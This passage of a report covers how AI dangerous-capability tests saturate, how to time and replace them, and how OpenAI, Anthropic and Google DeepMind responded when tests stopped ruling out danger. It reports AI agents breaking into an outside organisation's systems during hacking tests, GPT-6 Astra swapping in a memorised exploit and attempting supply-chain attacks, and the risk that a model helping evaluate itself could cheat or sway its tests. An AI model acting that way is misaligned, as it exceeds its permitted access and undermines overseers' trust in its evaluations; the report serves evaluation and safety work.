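| 12 hours | 3.6 months | 1,220 hours |
| 28 hours | 4 months | 1,770 hours |
| 40 hours | 3.6 months | 4,060 hours |

The 28-hour row shows what happens if the 12-hour estimate is too low by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler found possible. The last row is closest to the state of AI in late 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that the best models can do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles every 3.6 months. A 4,060-hour task would take one person about two years of full-time work, which is also how long the test is supposed to last.

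A test can saturate earlier than forecast if the estimated doubling time is too long, even if the team builds the test exactly as planned. AISI's estimate of the doubling time for hacking tasks fell from 8 months to 4.7 months in one winter, Help Net Security reported. A suite designed to last two years at the older rate would have had room for three doublings, which take only about 14 months at the newer rate.

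Fithian found that each doubling of task length was a roughly equal step for a model, but only on tasks far shorter than 770 hours, and nobody has comparable data on tasks that long. If long projects are partly bundles of short ones, as Cotra suspects, the test's real shelf life will be shorter than estimated.

### Buying time with alert levels and regular testing

A developer can also give itself more notice by setting an alert level below the capability threshold, as Google DeepMind does. A model that reaches the alert level isn't yet dangerous, but its developer should start preparing. Barnett and Thiergart call the gap between the alert level and the threshold a "safety buffer" and note that Google DeepMind's framework and Anthropic's first policy both discussed it explicitly.

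The notice is shorter than the buffer, because a model can pass the alert level just after one round of testing and go unnoticed until the next:

guaranteed notice = time from alert level to threshold − interval between tests − time to run the test

Suppose the real threshold is a 40-hour time horizon and the alert level is 10 hours. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the buffer between them is eight months. If the developer tests every three months and needs two weeks to get a result, it can count on only four and a half months' notice. To get eight months' notice, it would have to set the alert level at about five and a half hours.

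The developer may also need that notice to build safeguards, which take time too, as METR noted in its lessons from the laboratory trial. The filters that stop chatbots from helping with weapons probably took teams of engineers months to develop. The buffer should cover whichever takes longer, the new test or the new safeguards.

Developers can space their tests by the calendar or by increases in the computing power used for training. If the buffer is an eightfold increase in computing power and the developer tests after every fourfold increase, a test could come with only a twofold increase left before the threshold. Barnett and Thiergart point out that better algorithms and better use of an existing model can also raise a model's abilities, which a measure of computing power misses. Testing at calendar intervals catches those gains but can miss a very fast training run, so it is safer to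 test at whichever point comes first.

Regular testing suits evidence that takes too long to gather before each release. In its article on the laboratory trial, METR proposes in-depth trials about every six months to check whether the quick tests that companies run on each new model can still be trusted. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model is fairly easy. The proposal works only if a company can reverse its decision after release, for example by tightening the safeguards on a model it hosts. A company can't recall a model that people have downloaded.

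METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June makes a similar case about risks from AI systems that act against their developers' wishes. It finds assessing a whole company periodically much more promising than assessing one model at its public release. The first such company-wide assessment covered four companies' most capable internal models, which a test tied to public releases could miss.

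### Whether the warning comes first

Every buffer depends on a model gaining the warning ability well before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart describe how this assumption can fail. The gap between the two may be shorter than the interval between tests, the same improvement may produce both abilities at once, or the dangerous ability may not require the supposed warning ability at all. In 2024 they considered the assumption impossible to justify robustly, because no method could predict the size of the gap or whether there would be one.

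Later results give only a rough idea of the gap. In biology, OpenAI's o3 outscored most virologists on troubleshooting questions in early 2025, but METR reported that AI had no significant effect on whether novices could complete the core tasks in the laboratory trial that summer. Anyone who treated o3's score as an alert therefore had at least a few months to prepare.

A model first took over AISI's small, weakly defended hacking test network in April 2026. GPT-6 Astra, which later solved the hardened Zero Energy range, was public by September, five months later at most. That was just enough time to build a range like Zero Energy, but too little for a successor that takes eight months.

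A single release can also jump past both the alert level and the real threshold if the gap between them is narrow. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the time horizon of Anthropic's best model rose from 5.3 hours to about 12, a factor of 2.25. An alert level set at half the threshold could have given no warning, because one model could have been below the alert level and the next above the threshold.

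The clearest example comes from tests of how well models solve problems without first writing out their reasoning. This ability matters for safety because developers monitor models partly by reading that reasoning. A forecast based on data up to April 2026 estimated that the 50% time horizon for such problems could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably at 15 to 40 minutes. A developer that had set its alert level at 7 minutes and its threshold at 30 would have expected about two years between them, but Astra passed the alert level and may have passed the threshold too. The estimate for Astra is rough because it had nearly saturated the tasks.

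A buffer based on the average rate of progress is therefore too narrow. It should at least exceed the largest recent jump between two successive models, and also allow for the time between tests. In hacking, where a new model can succeed at every task its predecessor failed, even a buffer of that size may give no warning.

### Whether any fixed test can keep up

The METR researcher who estimated the cost of baselines doubts that better planning will be enough. If progress continues at its current rate, the researcher expects that by mid-2027 no score on a test from 2026 or earlier will rule out dangerous capabilities in the best models. Harder tests cost more and take longer to build, so models may saturate them before they are finished. Epoch AI staff were a little more hopeful when they discussed whether benchmarks are doomed. One said that most benchmarks last for months, and really good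 ones perhaps a year or two.

The prediction had not come true by September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra was still below OpenAI's thresholds on its research bugs and on one of its tests for Critical ability in biology. But the prediction looks plausible for tasks a computer can grade. A horizon of 40 hours in November 2026, doubling every 3.6 months, would reach about 160 hours by July 2027. A test would then need many tasks longer than four working weeks to keep the best models below 50%.

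Building tests faster would solve only part of the problem. The researcher points out that an accurate test of a dangerous model shouldn't be reassuring. Once models pass a threshold, a harder test for the same threshold can only reassure people falsely.

AI can shorten the lead time by helping to build the tests. METR found in its March–June report that AI agents can already complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks if progress is easy to check, and building a test includes a lot of such work. AI wrote practically all the code for ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's data. But AI is still weak at design. Newsroom America reported that METR's staff had models design evaluations and found none of them useful. Suppose an eight-month lead time consists of two months of design, three of building, two of baselines and one of validation and adoption. If AI halves the building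 time, the total falls to six and a half months, which is still too long if the current test fails in six. A model that helped build a test would also be better placed to cheat on it.

More money can pay for several tests at once and for more people to provide baselines, but it can't shorten a 19-week task. METR's article on the laboratory trial argues that the shortage is mainly of skilled people, especially those who can run a complicated study, and that cost is less of a barrier.

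Tests based on real work might last longer. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the projections are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months if horizons double every four months. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew more slowly than the projections from June to October. This is a good reason to expect messy research tasks to outlast tidy ones. It applies less to hacking, where a computer can usually check whether an attack worked.

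Slowing AI development would give test builders more time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. If that model were the one to beat the old test, a six-week delay would cover most of the two-month shortfall in the example above.

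The delay may help the field as a whole much less. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) models it as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research in the meantime, and its delay doesn't require competitors to wait. To allow an eight-month lead time, a slowdown would probably have to last for months and include every company whose next model could saturate the test.

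## Choosing what the next test should be

A maintainer who needs to replace a test can refresh it, build a harder one, measure something other than accuracy, use unsolved problems, or turn to evidence other than test scores. The choice depends on whether the successor has to rank models or rule out danger.

A harder test usually remains useful for ranking models longer, as long as some models get some of it right. But a test can be too hard to help rule out danger, because the proxy argument works only if the proxy is easier than the dangerous act. In the invented example near the start, a fail divided the odds of danger by 40. Suppose the maintainer switches to a test so hard that dangerous models fail it 60% of the time and harmless ones always fail. A fail then divides the odds by only 1.7, which makes the new test almost useless for safety decisions even though it is far from saturated.

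A successor test that can rule out danger therefore has to be too hard for today's best models but easier than the dangerous act. This range of suitable difficulty shrinks as models improve, and disappears once a model can do the dangerous act.

### Refreshing the same test

The easiest successor to build is the old test with new questions. OpenAI made one for ExploitBench, on which GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5%. ExploitBench uses flaws that were already public, so a model's training data may have included descriptions of them. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a task in which Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different known flaw and used that to break in instead.

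The rebuilt version has 20 serious flaws in the same JavaScript engine, all made public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 39.0% and Sol scored 5.5%. Sol's score is too low because the test stopped each attempt after 300 turns. With looser limits, Sol scored 11.5%, which reduces Astra's lead from seven times Sol's score to about three and a half times.

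Memorisation probably doesn't explain the whole drop from 100% to 39.0%. The original score combines the exploit abilities a model demonstrates over five attempts at each flaw, whereas the rebuilt test measures how often the model manages to run arbitrary code on the target. The newer flaws may also be harder, and OpenAI warns that some may not allow such an attack at all, so the highest possible score may be below 100%. To isolate the effect of memorisation, OpenAI would have to score both sets the same way and match the flaws for difficulty.

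The rebuilt test was quick to make, as it includes flaws disclosed in August and OpenAI described it on September 1. But developers will need a new set of flaws once they train a model on data from after August, which may include the current ones. Developers can use the test to rank models again, but the results were not reassuring about Astra, which found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

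New questions make a test useful again only if memorisation caused the high scores. OpenAI also tried SRE-Bench, a new test in which models work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, so the test was nearly saturated when OpenAI first reported the results.

Another low-effort option is to keep harder versions of the same tasks in reserve. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks at several levels of difficulty. The best score rose from about 20% at its launch in June 2025 to 83.1% in April 2026, and several companies now claim more than 90%, according to depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*. Testers could move to Level 0, the hardest, without writing new tasks.

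Live hacking contests use new puzzles each time, and the human teams provide a baseline. Anthropic's *Cyber competitions* presents them as another way to evaluate models, and in some, teams defend a network against live attackers. But the organisers choose the date and the difficulty, so a developer can't repeat the same contest for its next model.

### Harder tests of the same kind

Irregular began building FrontierCyber about six months before releasing it in late June 2026. *FrontierCyber* describes challenges on real phones, routers, databases and hosted services, with their normal defences in place where possible. Each challenge specifies a goal, such as reading the messages on a phone, and a starting position, such as an app with no special permissions. Irregular does not plant flaws or suggest a route to the goal. The model proves success by returning a hidden string that it could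 reach only by achieving the goal.

Irregular also leaves markers that reveal partial progress. For example, it installs an app with a unique name on a phone. A browser has no legitimate way to learn which apps are installed, so if that name appears in the reasoning of a model working through the browser, the model has probably found a leak, even if it never reaches the goal. Markers like this could provide the early warning that Zero Energy's pass rate did not.

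On the same set of 226 challenges, Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, Irregular found:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty predictions were poor below the Elite level. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Irregular doesn't know the solution to a challenge in advance, so it estimates the difficulty from properties such as the programming language, how closely experts have already examined the software, and how many steps an attack would probably need. It then corrects the estimate after models have tried the challenge. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE*, which describes an earlier scoring system, likewise calls that system a framework for making a judgement and not an objective score.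 A safety framework shouldn't base a capability threshold on a label such as "Hard" until results have confirmed the label.

Astra's zeros on Elite challenges did not rule out the ability to break into hardened systems. OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the most serious level of danger, because it had broken into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The tests used different targets, and OpenAI may have put more effort into elicitation.

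FrontierCyber is also hard to use for forecasting. Its software changes, and secret flaws become public, which may make the challenges easier, so Irregular compares models only if they run on the same version at the same time. To get a trend, someone would have to rerun the older models whenever a new one is tested. A more realistic test can therefore lack the score history needed to fit a curve.

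A hard tier may not last long once models begin to solve it. Models scored near zero on the hardest tasks in Irregular's older Atomic suite until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn, according to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. Tests of longer attacks have lasted somewhat better. For CyScenarioBench, Irregular studies real incidents, identifies the decisions the attackers faced, and builds new networks that require the same decisions (*CyScenarioBench*). Astra averaged 59%, which leaves plenty of room to rank models, but it solved 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once, so the test can no longer rule out much.

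Adding active defenders makes a cyber range harder without requiring a new network. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports that AI attackers succeeded 41–100% of the time on undefended ranges and 0–55% when AI defenders were watching and responding. It argues that such ranges will keep their headroom because advances in AI strengthen both attackers and defenders.

Testing models against an AI defender that is kept up to date helps keep scores off the ceiling, but it measures danger poorly. If attack and defence improve equally, the score stays the same while the risk to a hospital with no AI defender rises. To address this, a maintainer can run each model twice, once against an up-to-date defender and once against a defender that never changes. Scores against the fixed defender show whether attackers are getting stronger, though models will eventually saturate that version too.

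In 2026, AI agents acted against real outside systems during cyber testing, and these incidents have also made any such test more expensive to host securely.

### Getting more from a used-up test

Developers often retire a test once its accuracy scores bunch together at the top. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that this wastes information. The paper studies CORE-Bench Hard, a set of 45 tasks in which an AI agent receives a published paper's code and data and must reproduce its results.

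Strong agents exposed faults in the tasks that weaker agents had not got far enough to reach. Nadgir and colleagues found 15 errors and 20 tasks with shortcuts, such as an answer already in one of the files. They corrected these and added new tasks, for a total of 39, but the best agent still scored 100% and several others scored 97.4%. Scores bunched in the same way on 19 tasks mostly from other fields, so the saturation was real.

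Agents with the same accuracy still differed in other ways. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 on its high reasoning setting both scored 97.4%, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less. In repeated runs, agents passed 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of only 32.1%, and their confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Such unreliable confidence could matter a lot in biology, where a novice can't easily check a model's advice.

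The scaffold mattered most. GPT-5.4 on its medium setting scored 94.9% with one scaffold and 51.3% with another. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with each of two scaffolds, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Choosing the best of three scaffolds for each task would have given it 100%. An attacker needs only one scaffold that works, so a tester who wants to rule out danger should count a task as solved if the model solves it with any scaffold.

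These measures can support an argument about who could afford to use a model for a dangerous task, but none of them restores a test's power to show that the model can't do the task. Many criminals couldn't afford an attack that takes $100,000 in computing, but they could afford one at the $168 that GPT-6.2 Astra needed on Zero Energy. David Slater of Armadin similarly told Axios that the next tests should measure how much effort or money an attack takes. But the median cost on Zero Energy fell by about 60% from one Astra model to the next, so an argument based on cost would not last long either.

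### Problems nobody has solved

A model can't have memorised the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. Tests made of such problems are most advanced in mathematics. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 open problems posed by Paul Erdős. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose problems he considered both important and hard. A model has $300 and 72 hours per problem to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check.

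On September 1, Epoch AI reported that an early version of GPT-6 Astra had solved two of the 68 problems and that four other models had solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the standard run. So even on problems this hard, the score depends on how much the tester spends.

Problems without a computer-checkable answer need a judge. *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collected 82 open problems in mathematics and theoretical physics and had four AI models judge each solution. Astra had the highest average score, 14.0%, but the judges disagreed, crediting it with 15, 13, 9 and 9 solutions. The count of 15 came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which is made by the same company as Astra. It credited Qwen3.8-Max with only two solutions, while Qwen credited itself with six. Judges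 may favour related models, or some may be better at spotting errors.

The judges also graded partial progress, which can separate models that rarely solve anything. They credited Kimi-K3 with a solution or substantial progress in 74% of reviews, compared with 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Sol got slightly more credit for full solutions. But the judges disagreed widely about what counted as substantial.

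A problem is no longer a reliable test once someone publishes a solution, because later models may have read it. Epoch AI therefore plans to leave out any problem solved before a model's training data ends and compare models on the rest. The set will shrink as problems are solved, unless new ones replace them. *UQ* (2025), a collection of unanswered questions from online communities and other sources, has a pool of more than 7,000 candidate replacements.

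A failure on an unsolved problem is hard to interpret. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026) points out that if a system can't improve a mathematical bound, the bound may already be the best possible. Epoch AI has faced similar uncertainty with another set of open problems. According to the change log on its *FrontierMath* page, it removed one problem because it was no longer confident that a solution small enough to check exists, two because its checking programs were unreliable, and others because a solution would not be notable enough. The highest achievable score on such a test is unknown, so forecasters can't tell how close the test is to saturation.

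Unsolved problems have a more basic limit as tests of dangerous capabilities, because failing to solve one is almost no evidence that a model is safe. A problem that no expert has solved is usually harder than causing the harm a safety framework is trying to prevent, so a model can fail it and still be dangerous. Solving one is still strong evidence of ability.

In hacking, the equivalent is a flaw that nobody has reported. FrontierCyber uses these, and when a model finds one, Irregular tells the product's maker, who can fix it. In biology, the equivalent would be an open problem in making a pathogen more dangerous. The correct answer could do harm, so testers have to use harmless stand-ins, such as the virus shell in OpenAI's test.

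### Evidence beyond test scores

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, reviewed 56 sources on measuring AI and sorted them into 16 approaches, including human ratings, field experiments and the cost of reaching a given score. None of the approaches produced a single number that could replace the others. Four kinds of evidence are most relevant to a maintainer whose test scores no longer reassure anyone.

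**Uplift trials** measure what people can do with a model's help, which is closer to misuse than any test the model takes alone. Their results can contradict high test scores, as in the Active Site trial, where novices with AI did no better in the laboratory than those without it. They can also measure a skill after its test has saturated. Nadgir and colleagues had five researchers reproduce results from 20 papers, sometimes with an AI agent and sometimes without. Working without the agent took 2.11 times as long. That probably understates the benefit, because 5 of the 25 unaided sessions hit the three-hour limit. But all five participants were co-authors of the study, and they had no verified answers to check their results against.

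People often complain that newer models come out before trial results do. Small computer-based trials like this one can avoid that problem, but their results carry wide uncertainty. A trial is also worth running only if its result could change a decision. Ghanem said in 2025 that AISI's cyber team had cut back on trials of targeted phishing because the evidence for that risk was already good enough.

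**Structured expert judgement** can assess capabilities for which no one has built a test. In the method Ghanem described, an expert works on a hard hacking task with a model, giving hints and finding out what it takes to get the task solved. In a looser version, the expert plays an unskilled attacker and asks the model to talk through a plan. Ghanem acknowledged that the results are qualitative. That hardly matters when experts and a model produce a working attack, as with Astra, because anyone can check whether the attack works. It matters much more when they fail, because another expert might have succeeded.

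Organisers can make a negative judgement more credible by fixing the questions in advance, having experts answer separately before discussing them, and publishing the range of answers. Costa notes that statistical models can separate how strict a rater is from the quality of what they rated. These models require several experts to rate the same work, and few panels are large enough.

**Outside assessors** can check claims that a developer has an interest in making. AISI can test models with their hacking filters switched off, which an ordinary user can't do, and as a state body it can draw on national security expertise that companies lack. But assessors depend on the developer for access, often for only a short time before release. They can say in their reports what they weren't shown, as METR did when Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in its assessment. Readers can then give the conclusion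 less weight.

**Monitoring real use** shows whether people do the things that tests suggested they could. AISI has analysed 177,000 tools for AI agents to learn which tasks agents perform. Field tests provide similar evidence on a smaller scale. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* warns that tests in artificial environments reveal little about real-world use. In one field test, AISI spent two weeks using models to look for security mistakes in a copy of its research platform, and found several real ones.

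Monitoring for misuse comes too late to inform the decision to release a model, and it misses attackers who hide well or run a downloaded model on their own computers. If it detects no misuse, that may just mean the safeguards are working. Monitoring is most useful for checking the other evidence. If a test suggested that a model was harmless and people then misuse it, the maintainer learns that the test was too hard or too narrow, or that it failed to bring out the model's full abilities.

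### Setting the difficulty before launch

Piloting a new test on current models is the best way to avoid launching one that is already saturated. The pilot should use the strongest model available, including unreleased ones if developers will share them, with the best scaffold and a large budget. For a test that ranks models, a reasonable starting score for the best model is 10–30%. The best model started at 17.5% on Cybench, which lasted 18 months. The best score on CyberGym started at about 20% and reached 83.1% in ten months.

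If every model scores zero, Ghanem's method of giving hints can show roughly how far away success is. The next model will probably solve a task that the current one solves after one hint, while a task that the current one can't solve after ten hints may stay unsolved for longer. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that saves money on pilots by repeating runs where the result is still uncertain and stopping where it is precise enough.

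The test should include some tasks that no current model solves, to leave room for later models. Someone has to prove that these tasks are possible, or scores may level off below 100% however capable models become. An expert can solve a hacking task first, for example, and keep the solution private. A set of 100 tasks might include 20 that current models usually solve, 50 that they sometimes solve and 30 that they never solve. The maintainer should report results on the last group separately, because the first success there is a signal to start on the next test. If the test has to rule out danger, even these 30 tasks must be easier than the dangerous act.

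The old and new tests also need to overlap, or every trend will break at the changeover. A maintainer can run the same models on both tests or carry some of the old tasks into the new one. Costa describes the relation between the two with a straight line:

new score = a + b × old score

If the slope b is 1, the new test only shifts every score by the same amount, and the measured rate of progress stays the same. Costa applied this to seven models with time horizons on both of METR's earlier suites, using a scale where each doubling counts as one step. The slope was 1.21 (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39), so one doubling on the old suite corresponded to about 1.2 on the new one, and progress looked a fifth faster after the change. That would shorten a doubling time of 165 days to 137, which accounts for most of the drop to 131 that METR reported.

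Seven models are too few to estimate the slope precisely. Costa calculated that the comparison could reliably detect only a slope that differs from 1 by at least about 25%, and that detecting a 10% difference would take roughly 23 to 31 models, more than most maintainers have. Choosing models whose scores span the whole range of the old test reduces the number needed, and open-weight models are useful here because nobody can withdraw them.

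The result also depends on the scale. For six models tested on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, the slope was 0.98 on a logistic scale and 1.98 on a logarithmic one. A maintainer should choose the scale before seeing the results.

Overlap is useful only if both tests measure the same ability. A simple check is whether models that do well on one also do well on the other. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.99 between the easy and hard versions of a science test, but 0.80 between the 2024 and 2025 versions of the mathematics contest AIME, partly because few models took both. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) uses a stricter check: whether a single ability estimated from both tests better predicts results on individual questions. The stricter check is worth the extra work because newer models tend to be better at everything, which alone can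 make scores on unrelated tests correlate.

### Decision table

If the old test saturated because models memorised it, the maintainer should refresh it first, since that takes only weeks. If models are really solving the tasks but are probably still below the danger threshold, a harder test is worth building, and experts can probe the models during the months before it is ready. If models may already have passed the threshold, the money is better spent on trials, experts and outside assessors than on another test of the same ability.

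The costs and shelf lives below are rough judgements based on the cases above.

| Option | What it can rule out | Cost | Speed | Expected shelf life | Likely way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refreshed questions | The same danger as before, if memorisation was the problem | Low | Weeks | Until models train on newer data | Models solve the new questions honestly |
| Harder tests | Attacks under the tested conditions and budget | High | About six months | One or two model generations | Low scores reflect weak elicitation |
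| Active defenders | Attacks on networks with similar defences | High | Months | Long for ranking, short for ruling out danger | A steady score hides stronger attackers |
| Cost and reliability on the old test | At most, cheap or dependable attacks | Low | Days to weeks | Months | Costs fall with the next model |
| Unsolved problems | Almost nothing | About $20,000 per model for 68 problems | Days to run | One use per problem | The problem may be impossible |
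| Uplift trials | Large benefits for the kind of people tested | Up to about $2 million | Weeks to more than a year | About one model generation | Too small, or out of date |
| Expert judgement | Little alone, more with a large panel | Moderate | Weeks | No fixed limit | Experts miss a method that works |
| Outside assessors | Dangers the developer overlooked or played down | Moderate | Weeks | As long as access lasts | The developer withholds evidence |
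| Monitoring of real use | Nothing before release | Continuing | Continuous | No fixed limit | Misuse goes undetected |

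## What developers did when their tests stopped ruling danger out

When a test can no longer rule out a dangerous capability, the developer's decision about what to do with the model depends mostly on who has to prove what. Suppose a company puts the chance that its model has crossed a capability threshold at 30%. Passing a test like the saturated one in the earlier example, which multiplies the odds by only 1.03, raises the chance to 31%. Given this same evidence, a policy that requires safeguards until the company shows the model is below the threshold would require them, while a policy that requires safeguards only after the company shows the model is above it would not.

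Developers have treated the threshold as crossed, replaced the test, relied on judgement, or rewritten the commitment. They have often combined these responses.

### Treating the threshold as crossed

Anthropic's policy required stricter safeguards, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), for any model that had reached certain thresholds or that the company had not yet shown to be far enough below them. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic said it had not determined whether the model needed ASL-3 but was applying the safeguards anyway. It said this let it develop and refine them before it needed them.

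Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began putting ASL-3 safeguards in place before Claude Opus 4. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require them, but the company expected that later models would. The safeguards include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and answers in real time and block dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. There are also more than 100 security controls, mainly to prevent theft of the model. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold for requiring them.

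OpenAI did much the same. In June 2025, as its models neared the High threshold for biology, it described how it was strengthening safeguards and expanding testing. The next month it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can act on the web, as High for biology, though it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice make a weapon. OpenAI first treated a model as High for hacking in February 2026.

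Google DeepMind's alert levels are meant to prompt action before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert level for hacking, but not the Critical Capability Level. The company responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. Later that year Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert level for chemical and biological weapons, and the company released it with extra safeguards as a precaution.

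Under this approach, the developer has to show that a model is below the threshold before dropping the safeguards. If its tests can't rule out dangerous capabilities, the safeguards tend to stay.

Outsiders with access to the model can check whether it refuses dangerous requests and can try to get around its safeguards, but they can't see whether the safeguards cover every user. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The public learned about this only because Anthropic disclosed it, and according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had not noticed the gap earlier.

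### Replacing the test

A better test can turn "we can't rule it out" into a definite answer. OpenAI's framework counts a model as Critical in hacking if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

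On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule this out for GPT-6 Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of evaluations and expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training, and said it would work with government agencies to test the model.

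Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was not enough to determine whether the model was Critical. After the rebuilt test and the expert-led attacks on hardened software described earlier, OpenAI concluded by September 1 that it was, making Astra the first model it had placed at that level.

OpenAI still decided to release Astra because it judged that the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". On tests in which people or programs try to trick a model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's separate filters and monitoring would have to catch the rest. At first, only a small group of testers would have access to the most advanced hacking abilities.

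OpenAI's 2025 framework called for halting further development of a Critical model until the company had specified its safeguards. It is debatable whether OpenAI met this commitment, because it halted only some of the work. It had already paused certain training for two weeks after AI agents taking the ExploitGym test broke into another organisation's systems, though Astra was not involved. It held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, while continuing smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On August 28, four days before it confirmed the Critical rating, it restarted a large run. OpenAI kept the commitment if it had specified adequate safeguards by then, but the company itself decided what was adequate.

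Once a test shows that a model has a dangerous capability, the model's abilities are no longer in question, and the developer has to show that its safeguards work. Tests of safeguards can saturate too. Anthropic built several harder ones for Claude Opus 4.6 because the older tests were close to saturation.

A positive finding is also easier for outsiders to check than a negative one. OpenAI was reporting two of the flaws Astra found to the software's maintainers, who can confirm they are real. But outsiders can't rerun the rebuilt version of ExploitBench, because OpenAI keeps it internal.

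A replacement test is less useful if nobody says which result would indicate danger. Anthropic has moved much of its biology testing from quizzes to trials in which experts use the model on hard scientific projects. In the results for Claude Mythos 5.2, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), no team's report, with this model or earlier ones, had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold for novel weapons, but asked what higher number would have put it above.

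### Relying on judgement

Under Anthropic's policy in early 2026, a model would cross the AI research threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic would then need ASL-3 security and a written case that it had identified the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and reduced them to an acceptable level.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored roughly at the limits Anthropic had set in advance for ruling this out. The company nevertheless decided in February that the model had not crossed the threshold. It relied on staff impressions of how the model handled long, complex work and on the survey described earlier, in which none of 16 staff believed, after follow-up questions, that the model could replace an entry-level researcher.

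Anthropic officially found that Opus 4.6 didn't require the precautions tied to the threshold, but took them anyway. The model already had ASL-3 security, and Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by the model to the standard that crossing the threshold would have required. It had promised such reports when it released Opus 4.5, explaining that ruling out the threshold now took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

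The survey was still a weak basis for that finding. The 16 staff were all judging the same model, often from similar experience, so zero out of 16 is weaker evidence than zero successes in 16 independent attempts would be, and they had to guess what the model might do with better tools, which is hard. Anthropic also acknowledged that, under time pressure, it had used Opus 4.6 extensively to fix the software that was evaluating the model. It did not think this posed a significant risk, but said that such reliance could let a misaligned model influence its own tests.

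Anthropic's internal teams wrote the assessment, another internal team criticised it, and the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy made the decision. Outside experts only advised. In May, METR (2026) published two reviews of the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report. One covered the report as METR first received it, and the other covered it with the changes METR expected Anthropic to make. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic had based its conclusion about risk mainly on the survey. METR considered the survey weak evidence and the conclusion inadequately supported.

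In August Anthropic kept its rating of the risk at "low", but with less confidence. METR then reviewed this judgement using much the same evidence, including a private version of the report and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low. But the two disagreed about an early warning threshold, which METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed.

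The next disagreement was over whether Claude Mythos 5.2 had reached Anthropic's threshold. That threshold requires the pace of progress to double, and AI must plausibly account for much of the increase in a way that suggests still faster progress to come. Anthropic decided that the model was below it. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic's decision, citing METR's later estimate that progress at the company had sped up by a factor of about 1.9. METR's range was too wide to settle whether the pace had doubled.

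When a developer relies on judgement, the burden of proof tends to shift to whoever thinks the model is dangerous. gentic.news argues that gaps in measurement bias developers towards deciding that a model hasn't crossed a threshold, because they need positive evidence to say that it has. It suggests adding intermediate warning levels that would require caution on weaker evidence. In biology, Anthropic has partly avoided the problem by adding safeguards against novel weapons even though it judged Claude Mythos 5 to be below the threshold for them.

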